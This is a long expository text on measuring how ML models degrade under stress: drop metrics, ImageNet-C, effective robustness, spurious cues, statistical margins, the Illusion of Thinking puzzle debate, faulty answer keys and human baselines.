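The averages are identical, but the simulator missed eight of the 20 real failures and produced eight false ones. An engineer who used it to decide what to repair would spend 40% of their effort on faults that don't occur on the road.

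A simulator that matches ordinary cases perfectly can still be wrong about extreme ones, because different causes can take over. On a wet road, a tyre loses grip gradually as speed rises until it starts to ride on a film of water, and then the car can barely steer. A simulator fitted to light rain could match every ordinary drive and still give the car far too much grip in a storm. Similarly, a version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones matched the full version on everyday weather and weaker storms, but it would have supplied no realistic Category 5 storms for testing other systems.

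A few real extreme events are not enough to validate a simulator. Even if it agrees with reality in all five available severe cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 45%, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. The evidence is weaker if the five cases are similar storms.

The builder can also test the simulator by withholding severe real events, fitting it only to milder ones and checking whether it reproduces the severe ones. For the wet road, this could mean fitting it to drives in up to two millimetres of standing water and comparing its predictions with track tests in four, six and eight. If its predicted stopping distances are right up to six millimetres and wrong at eight, the builder should not rely on passing results from simulations of water deeper than six millimetres. A simulated failure at those depths is still worth investigating, because engineers can try to reproduce it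 on the track.

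## Measuring how sharply performance falls

A stress test produces a list of right and wrong answers, which the tester has to turn into a measure of how much the stress hurt. If a is a model's ordinary accuracy and a′ is its accuracy under stress, the simplest measures are

absolute drop = a − a′,

relative drop = (a − a′) / a,

ratio of error rates = (1 − a′) / (1 − a).

Here they are for two invented models that take the same tests.

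| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy under stress | 60% | 66% |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 24 points |
| Relative drop | 25% | 27% |
| Ratio of error rates | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Model B is the better choice for stressed conditions because it makes fewer mistakes there, even though its performance falls further by all three measures. The drops are still useful for planning. The absolute drop is the number of extra mistakes per 100 cases. The ratio of error rates matters to a hospital that pays someone to correct each mistake, because under stress model B would give that person 3.4 times as much work. But the ratio makes very accurate models look fragile. A model whose error rate rises from 1% to 4% has a ratio of 4, although its accuracy falls by only three percentage points.

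The relative drop doesn't account for what a model could score by guessing. If the test has two equally common answers, guessing scores 50%. A then starts 30 points above guessing and ends 10 points above it, losing 67% of its advantage. B goes from 40 points above guessing to 16 and loses 60%, so A falls further on this measure. A tester should publish both accuracies and the guessing rate so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

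### ImageNet-C's two scores

ImageNet-C compares each model's errors with AlexNet's. Let E(s, c) be a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* defines the corruption error as

CE(c) = Σ_s E(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c),

and the mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. The relative form first subtracts each model's error rate on clean pictures:

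Relative CE(c) = Σ_s [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ_s [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

With Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet's error rate rose from 43.5% to an average of 88.6%, and ResNet-50's rose from 23.9% to about 71%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 71 / 88.6, or 80%, while its relative corruption error is about 47 / 45, or 104%. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 averages 76.7% on the first measure and 105.0% on the second. Models A and B show the same pattern. With A as the baseline, B's corruption error is 34 / 40, or 85%, and its relative corruption error is 24 / 20, or 120%.

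A model that improves on both mean corruption error and the relative score has gained more than general accuracy. DenseNet-121 has a slightly higher error rate on clean images (25.6%) than ResNet-50, but it does better on both measures, with a mean corruption error of 73.4% and a relative score of 92.8%.

The relative score can be unstable when a corruption hardly affects the baseline. JPEG compression raised the error rate of AlexNet, the baseline, by only 17 points and that of SqueezeNet, a small network, by about 39 points, which gives SqueezeNet a relative corruption error of 229%. SqueezeNet's average over all 15 corruptions is 117.9%, but would be about 110% without JPEG compression.

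Both scores count mistakes but don't measure how often a model's answer changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made ImageNet-P, which turns each picture into a short sequence of slightly altered frames. The flip probability is how often the model's top answer changes from one frame to the next. When a picture gradually changed in size, ResNet-18's answer flipped 15.6% of the time. VGG-19, an older network, had a higher mean corruption error than ResNet-18 but flipped less often on average. A low flip probability doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a model that always answers "dog" never flips.

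### Severity curves and breaking points

Mean corruption error averages over severities, so it can hide the severity at which a model stops working. Two more invented models, C and D, both average 64.6%.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 88% | 86% | 83% | 52% | 14% |
| Model D | 80% | 73% | 65% | 57% | 48% |

A severity curve plots accuracy against severity. C's curve is almost flat up to severity 3 and then drops steeply, while D's declines by seven to nine points with each step in severity. C is the better choice for a machine that operators switch off at severity 4, but D is better for one that has to keep running.

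The breaking point depends on the pass level. At a pass level of 70% accuracy, model C breaks at severity 4 and model D at severity 3. At 55%, C still breaks at severity 4, but D doesn't break until severity 5. This is another reason to choose the pass level before seeing any scores.

An average over severities also treats them as equally common. If the five severities made up 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3% of the cases in use, C's expected accuracy would be 82% and D's 73%. These figures describe ordinary operation well, but they barely reflect the rare cases at severity 5, where C is wrong 86% of the time.

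The shape of a curve also depends on how the builder spaced the steps. Suppose the five severities are fog with visibility of 400, 300, 200, 50 and 20 metres. C's sudden fall between severities 3 and 4 could reflect the large gap between 200 and 50 metres. The tester should plot visibility in metres on the horizontal axis and add tests at 150 and 100 metres to locate the fall more exactly.

### Weak groups and misplaced confidence

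The worst-group score is the lowest accuracy in any group of examples:

a_worst = min_g a_g.

The worst-group score exposes weaknesses that an overall average hides, as with the comment classifier in WILDS. However, the lowest of many scores is likely to be low partly by chance. If a model is truly 80% accurate in each of 20 groups, and the test has 100 examples per group, its worst-group score will be around 72% or 73%. The tester can check a bad result by collecting new examples for that group alone.

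Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a score called Harmony that measures how well a benchmark's average represents its parts. They group questions that a model handles similarly, then weight each group by its size and by how close its accuracy is to the average. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, scaled from 0 to 1, and is high when the weight is spread evenly over the groups. Harmony varied widely across 36 language models and 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. When they removed overly similar questions from benchmarks with low Harmony, average accuracies shifted substantially, including on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions.

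Harmony is less useful for finding a dangerous weakness because Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure how close each group's accuracy is to the average relative to the typical spread between groups. Five equally large groups with accuracies of 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% therefore get the same Harmony as five with 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, although the second set's worst group is ten points lower. A stress test should report the group scores themselves.

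Testers should also check whether the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%. A common measure sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b. Suppose that model B's average confidence is 90% on the ordinary test, which matches its accuracy, and 85% under stress, when its accuracy is 66%. A system that refers cases to a person when confidence is below 80% would then refer too few of them.

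Good calibration on ordinary data doesn't guarantee good calibration under stress. D'Amour and colleagues compared two classifiers of diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random numbers used in the last stage of training. Their calibration was nearly identical on images from the types of camera used in training, but clearly different on images from a new type of camera.

### Effective robustness

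B fell further than A, but B also started higher, and a bigger fall may be normal for a more accurate model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, correct for this by first working out how accurate a typical model would be under the same stress. They plotted the ordinary and stressed accuracies of 78 ImageNet classifiers trained without any special robustness method, and fitted a line β through the points. A model's effective robustness is its height above or below that line:

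ρ = a′ − β(a).

Suppose the line predicts 60% accuracy under stress for model A, which has 80% ordinary accuracy, and 72% for model B, which has 90%. If A scores 60% under stress and B scores 66%, A's effective robustness is 60 − 60 = 0 points and B's is 66 − 72 = −6 points. B is still the better model to use under stress, but it is less robust than other models with the same ordinary accuracy, so its developers have reason to look for a fault in its training.

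Fitting the line requires many comparison models, which should cover the range of accuracies in question. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Taori and colleagues fit the line after converting each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper limit. The conversion makes a large difference outside the range of the data. For a model with 99% ordinary accuracy, a straight line through the two predictions above gives 83% under stress if drawn in plain percentages and 93% if drawn in converted values. If that model scored 88% under stress, it would look robust by the first line and fragile by the second.

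Some datasets need more than one fitted line. The makers of ImageNet-A used ResNet-50 models to filter its pictures. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to guessing on ImageNet-A, but above that level each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines on either side of ResNet-50. With a single line, the newer models would have seemed more robust because of how the makers selected the pictures.

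A training method can raise effective robustness and still lower a model's stressed accuracy. To detect this, Taori and colleagues use relative robustness, which is the stressed accuracy with the method minus the stressed accuracy without it. They tested networks trained on adversarial examples on video, counting an answer as correct only if the network also recognised nearby frames. These networks averaged 6.7 points above the line, but their stressed accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average than that of comparable networks trained without the method. Their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far that the line predicted an even lower stressed accuracy. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

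### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness has a clear meaning only if ordinary models lie close to the line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how often they do. They trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and much older methods, and measured each model's accuracy on data from its training distribution and on shifted data. They converted the accuracies with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which has much the same effect as the logarithm above. R² measures how closely the points follow a line, and 1 is a perfect fit.

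| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new version of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from WILDS | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from WILDS, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs from WILDS, without pretraining | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

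Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data generally moved it along the line relating accuracy on ordinary data to accuracy on shifted data, not off it. A developer who knows this line can predict a new model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary data. The predicted accuracy is normally lower, because the line is usually well below the one where the two accuracies are equal.

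Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On the tumour images in WILDS, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise's pattern of variation matched that of the pictures.

A simple mathematical model suggests why a line should appear at all. Imagine two classes as round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, separated by a linear classifier. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. Miller and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

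Φ⁻¹(a′) ≈ (α / γ) Φ⁻¹(a).

If α / γ is 0.7, an accuracy of 80% falls to 72% and one of 95% falls to 87%. The random movement hardly matters because, with so many dimensions, it is almost always nearly perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses. The proof assumes that the shift's direction is unrelated to what the classifier has learned. If someone chooses the direction with knowledge of the models, the relationship can fail to hold.

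### Tests of misleading cues

Spurious cues are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. A shift that removes such a cue is closely related to what the classifier has learned. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a test of whether models rely on spurious cues should therefore not produce a straight line when models' out-of-distribution accuracy is plotted against their in-distribution accuracy.

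Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses chest X-rays to explain the problem. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model had learned to rely on the tube. Suppose that 80% of the collapsed lungs in both the training data and the test set have a tube. A model that relies mainly on tubes finds all of these and 25% of the others, or 85% in total. A model that relies on the lungs themselves finds 78%, with or without a tube. In untreated patients, the tube model's score falls to 25% while the lung model's stays at 78%, so the ranking reverses. But at another hospital that also takes most of its X-rays after treatment, the tube model would probably still score higher. A researcher who tested many such models only there could find that their scores at the two hospitals fall close to a straight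 line, and conclude that shortcuts do no harm.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a distribution shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious cues. They show that when these conditions hold, the linear relationship between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears. They audited leading datasets, including some from WILDS, and found that most still showed this relationship. They conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious cues, and suggest looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that stop a cue from predicting the label.

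This criticism applies only to a particular use of the datasets. ImageNetV2, for example, can still measure how models handle a new sample of pictures. A missing line doesn't prove that a test is good either, since the line on CIFAR-10 also weakened when Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship, so that more accurate models do worse after the shift.

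A line can also hide failures within a dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Some of the subsets they found contained more than half of the shifted data, and the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was as low as −0.9. On chest X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The average can conceal such losses. For example, if a model gains ten points on 70% of the examples and loses ten on the other 30%, its average still rises by four.

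A search for examples with a chosen pattern will find some by chance, so testers should check each subset with models that played no part in the search. Chance is a less likely explanation for the X-ray failures because they share a medical condition.

Effective robustness is the wrong main score for a test of spurious cues, because it relies on a linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy that such a test should break. The test's builder can instead report each model's accuracy with and without the cue. For the X-rays, this means separate scores for collapsed lungs with tubes and without them.

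### Whether gains on synthetic stress carry over

Taori and colleagues used effective robustness to test whether models that handle artificial distortions well also handle natural shifts. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including 38 types of image corruption and seven natural shifts, among them ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Among models with special training methods or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the corruptions and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attacks. They found similar results for the other natural shifts.

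Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and its benefits were small and inconsistent. The best result on ImageNetV2 came from a network trained with 300 million extra images, which reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same collection was slightly below the line.

Hendrycks and colleagues were more hopeful in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They found that training on artificially altered images improved accuracy on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues confirmed this with their own measure, finding that combining AugMix with DeepAugment, a method introduced with ImageNet-R, put accuracy 11.2 points above the line.

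The results conflict only if all natural shifts are alike. ImageNet-R removes an object's usual texture, and augmentation that scrambles textures prepares a model for that change. Engstrom and colleagues attribute most of the fall in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to pictures that people also found less clear, and there is no obvious reason training on altered textures would help with those. The low correlation for ImageNetV2 may also be partly due to the narrow range of robustness. Even the most robust models were only about two points above the line, so small random errors could hide a real relationship.

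Taori and colleagues give strong evidence against using an average over many corruptions as a general measure of robustness, but weaker evidence about any particular pair of shifts. They found that accuracy on some corruptions, such as brightness and blur, predicted performance on some natural shifts better than accuracy on other corruptions did. But training on those corruptions did not give models much effective robustness on the natural shifts. A builder who wants to use artificial fog in place of real fog therefore has to check whether training that helps with one also helps with the other.

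### How much of a difference could be chance

All these measures come from a limited number of examples. If A and B each answer 500 stressed questions, and their scores are independent, the 95% margin on the difference between them is

1.96 √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 500) ≈ 0.06,

or about six points. B's lead is also six points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 12.

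Drops are even less certain because each one combines two scores. If the ordinary test also has 500 questions, the difference between A's drop of 20 points and B's drop of 24 has a margin of error of about seven points, so the results can't show which model falls further. B's effective robustness of −6 points has a margin of error of almost six points, not counting any error in the line.

A paired comparison usually reduces the margin at no extra cost. Both models answer the same 500 questions, and the tester counts how often one is right and the other wrong. For example:

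| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B right | 280 | 50 |
| B wrong | 20 | 150 |

The 430 questions on which both models are right or both are wrong contribute nothing to the difference in their scores. If b is the number that only B gets right, c the number that only A gets right and n the total, the margin is approximately

1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

With b = 50 and c = 20, the margin is 3.2 points, so B's true lead is probably between about three and nine points. This margin is much smaller than for independent samples because the models tend to get the same questions wrong. If b were 130 and c were 100, B would still lead by six points, but the margin would be 5.9, almost the same as for independent samples.

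When a program makes the stressed examples, the tester can pair them with their originals too. For each picture, the tester records whether each of the two models was right before and after the distortion, then subtracts one model's drop in accuracy from the other's. The tester averages this difference over all pictures. Versions of one picture at different severities are not independent evidence, just as problems from one template are not. To estimate the margin of error, the tester can therefore repeatedly draw pictures at random, keeping all versions of each one together, and see how much the average varies.

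Large test suites also produce false positives. ImageNet-C has 75 combinations of corruption and severity. If two models were equally good on all of them, testing each combination at the 5% significance level would still produce about four false differences on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing one comparison in advance and using the others only to suggest further tests.

### Identical training, different results

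More test examples can't remove the variation between training runs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger pretrained network, with different random choices in the last stage of training. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The corruptions are from ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

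| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures also did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. If a researcher trained one ResNet-50 with a new method and one without it, a five-point gain on pixelated pictures could easily be chance, because two identical training runs can differ by more than that. The margin of error on the difference between the two methods' averages is about three points with five runs of each, and about 1.5 points with 20.

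Two copies of a model can have similar scores but fail on different examples. Accuracy on ObjectNet varied by only a fraction of a point between the copies of ResNet-50, yet two copies typically gave different answers for 51% of the pictures, compared with 16% on ordinary ImageNet.

Language models can vary even more between training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI and tested every copy on HANS. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but between 0% and 66.2% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object. A researcher who trained only one copy could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order or that it often takes word order into account.

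Whether this variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A hospital testing one finished classifier needs to know how that classifier behaves, so other training runs are irrelevant. But it should repeat the stress test whenever the supplier retrains the classifier, even if the data, code and ordinary accuracy haven't changed. Showing that one architecture or training method is more robust than another requires several runs of each.

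## Telling a model's weakness from a fault in the test

A drop in accuracy can be far too large to be due to chance and still result from a faulty test. Some items may have no solution, the answer key may be wrong, or the model may be answering from clues that the dataset's builder left in by accident. A tester should check for these faults in a set order, because each check relies on the earlier ones. For instance, comparing a model with people reveals little if a tenth of the answer key is wrong.

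### Can the items be answered?

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once a problem becomes complex enough. The researchers used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the basic rules. Critics pointed out the same month that some of the problems had no solution.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
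|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs and a boat for two |
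| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

The models had to list every move, and a simulator carried out the moves. An answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens.

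On small puzzles, versions of the models without extended reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning versions. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, about eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, both scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles grew, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

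Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. The clearest fault was in River Crossing. If the boat holds k people, n pairs can cross only if

k ≥ 4 or n ≤ 2k − 1.

A three-person boat can get at most five pairs across, but Shojaee and colleagues also used it in puzzles with six or more pairs. A model could not score a point on those puzzles, even by correctly explaining that they were impossible.

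Lawsen also argued that the longest answers didn't fit within the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes 10(2ⁿ − 1) tokens, or about 41,000 for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. The token limit therefore rules out fair tests above 12 disks, but it can't explain failures at eight, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier draft put the maximum at six or seven disks because it assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step. Lawsen corrected the calculation after commenters pointed out that they don't.

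The corrected comment instead suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. But that is a different task, because programs for Tower of Hanoi are standard exercises and a model could reproduce one from memory without being able to carry out its steps.

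In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They argued that their main result still holds because the models fail on smaller puzzles too. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. This is good evidence that early stopping isn't the main cause, because a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves.

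### What the re-tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, even though no single answer was long. With ten trials per size, however, even ten failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A system of two models taking turns did worse, making mostly legal moves but going back and forth without finishing. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also re-tested Tower of Hanoi, using at most eight disks so that the token limit would not affect the results.

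The River Crossing results were very different. With only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can repeatedly row over and one pair can row back without separating any actor from their agent. The hardest puzzle had only five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of severity. The original scale also switched from a boat for two to a boat for three after three pairs, so it changed two things at once.

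The success with 100 pairs doesn't show that the original failures on small River Crossing puzzles were artefacts of the test. Shojaee and colleagues had tested other models, most of which failed the three-pair puzzle, which has a solution.

### A collapse or an accumulation of slips

A steep fall in accuracy may not mean that a model has stopped reasoning. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all L moves are right with probability p^L. In the Tower of Hanoi, a first error around move 50 suggests that about 2% of moves are wrong. At that rate, a model would complete the 255 moves for eight disks only 0.98²⁵⁵, or 0.6%, of the time. This matches the collapse, but the same rate would give only 53% success on the 31 moves for five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect. The error rate per move must therefore be higher in longer problems.

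Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a reason. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. They suggest that small errors in attention add up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token when the total passes a threshold. For a task of length c, they predict an accuracy of

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

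where r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. When q is 2, this becomes

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The simpler formula gives the following results for Tower of Hanoi if c is the number of moves and r is 0.0001, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 100% |
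| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |

The noise rate is the same in every row, but accuracy appears to collapse between six and nine disks. The scale exaggerates the drop because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted many of the results closely but deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. The close fits show that a sudden drop is compatible with a model that follows the right method but makes slips, though a good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause.

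Models normally choose each token partly at random, so Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out this source of mistakes by running DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off. It still collapsed at eight disks, though it had solved 18.2% of those puzzles with the randomness on. This shows random choice didn't cause the collapse, but the model's most probable token can also be wrong.

Newer models show similar drops. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond some level of complexity. They expected accuracy to decline gradually if a model was genuinely reasoning and abruptly if it was matching patterns. But an abrupt drop alone can't show which of these a model is doing. They estimate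 success on Tower of Hanoi as p^L, where p is the chance of getting each step right and L is the number of steps, and this falls steeply as L grows even if the model handles every step in the same way. They also define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, which every declining curve has.

A better approach is to find out which part of a step goes wrong. In *LEAD* (2026), the prompt contains the best strategy, and the model must write down every move and the resulting position. A tester can then tell whether the model chose a bad move or chose a good one but recorded the wrong position after it. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so earlier steps can't distract it.

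The finding still stands that several reasoning models from 2025 could not reliably solve Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks, even though the answer fitted easily within their output limits. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested still failed when given the procedure. The similar result for Checker Jumping is weaker evidence, because the researchers supplied a trial-and-error search, which left the models to find the solution. The impossible River Crossing puzzles are not evidence about any model, and nobody has shown that the failures come from a general barrier to reasoning.

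A builder can prevent most of this trouble before testing any model. They should remove any item that a solver program proves impossible, or accept "no solution" as the right answer to it. They should also work out the length of the shortest correct answer and set an output limit with ample room for that answer and the reasoning before it. After the test, it helps to record whether each failed answer contained a wrong step, was cut off at the limit, or ended unfinished before reaching it.

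### Are the marked answers right?

A problem can be solvable and still be graded incorrectly. A clear recent example is SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary benchmark rather than a stress test, in which models fix software bugs and automated tests check the fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

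That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% rate is so high partly because OpenAI audited problems that models had failed, and faulty problems are more common among those, as they are in adversarially filtered sets. The audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 problems are faulty, so the rate is not an estimate for the full set.

The stressed items in a stress test may contain more faults than the ordinary ones. Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 ordinary items and 300 of 1,000 stressed ones, an apparent drop of 20 points in accuracy. Experts review a random sample of the failures from each set and find that 10% of the ordinary failures and 40% of the stressed ones are due to faults in the answer key. Removing the faulty items leaves about 90 failures among 990 ordinary items and 180 among 880 stressed ones, which reduces the drop to about 11 points.

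| | Ordinary items | Stressed items |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent failures | 100 | 300 |
| Estimated faults in the key | 10 | 120 |
| Genuine failures | 90 | 180 |
| Sound items | 990 | 880 |
| Error rate on sound items | 9.1% | 20.5% |

The drop is now about 11 points. The model does have a weakness, but it is only a little over half as large as it first appeared.

Experts should solve each item without seeing the key or the model's answer. They should also check some of the items the model passed, because an answer key can accept wrong answers as well as reject right ones, and checking only the failures would miss the wrong answers it accepted.

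### Do people manage?

Once the items and the answer key are sound, the tester can check whether the stress makes the task harder for people as well as models. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) made this check for ImageNet and its attempted replication, ImageNetV2. Five trained people first went through 40,000 pictures from the two sets and recorded every label that applied, which avoids ObjectNet's problem with several objects in one picture. The five then classified pictures, choosing from all 1,000 classes.

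People were as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. On the 590 object classes, which exclude ImageNet's many animals, people scored 4% higher than the best model on ImageNet and 10% higher on ImageNetV2. The best models of 2020 had caught up with the best person across all the classes.

This result can hold alongside Engstrom and colleagues' finding that most of the drop came from pictures that people selected less often. Engstrom and colleagues' workers only picked pictures from a grid, and they may have passed over an unclear one that a trained person could identify with care. If the new pictures are less clear but still contain enough information for a correct answer, the drop is partly an effect of how Recht and colleagues chose them, and it is also evidence of a weakness in the models, because trained people could cope with the same change.

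The most useful comparison is between the two drops:

(a_model − a′_model) − (a_people − a′_people),

where a is accuracy on the ordinary set and a′ accuracy on the stressed one. If fog lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points and people's by 15, only five points are particular to the model. The full 20 points still matter to someone who plans to use the model in fog. They also suggest that replacing the model with a person would help less than expected.

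When people are tested for comparison with a model, the choice of people can change the result as much as the choice of model. For example, linguists did far better than crowdworkers on HANS, and the students who took the LAION-C test had very little time for each picture. A tester should use people with the skills that the real task requires, give them the same information as the model and a reasonable amount of time, and test them on both the standard set and the stress-test set.

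### Is it the training data or the model?

A model may fail a valid test because its training data never included the condition being tested, or because a model of that type can't learn to handle it. More varied training data fixes the first problem, while the second requires a different model. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) separate the two causes by training the model further on a small sample of the test data.

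In one method, researchers divide the stress test into a small training part and a part for scoring. They take a model already trained on the ordinary data, measure its accuracy on both the ordinary and stressed test sets, and train it further on some of the stressed examples. They stop training when accuracy on a separate set of ordinary examples has not improved for five passes through the training examples. Then they score the model on both test sets again and repeat the process with different numbers of stressed examples.

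- If the gap closes and ordinary accuracy stays high, the original training data probably lacked variety.
- If neither score changes, the model probably has a weakness that a few examples can't repair.
- If ordinary accuracy falls, the two datasets conflict in some way. They may have different proportions of each label, or one may contain clues that the other lacks.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests, using ESIM and a simpler language inference model. They also applied it to Jia and Liang's reading-comprehension test, Adversarial SQuAD, using the models BiDAF and QANet.

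| Stress test | Result of the extra training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap ("and true is true") and negation ("and false is not true") | 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's gap | Gap closes |
| Spelling errors | Little improvement, even for a version of ESIM that reads individual letters | No real change |
| Length mismatch (five tautologies added to the premise) | Little improvement, though ESIM's gap was only 2.5 points | No real change |
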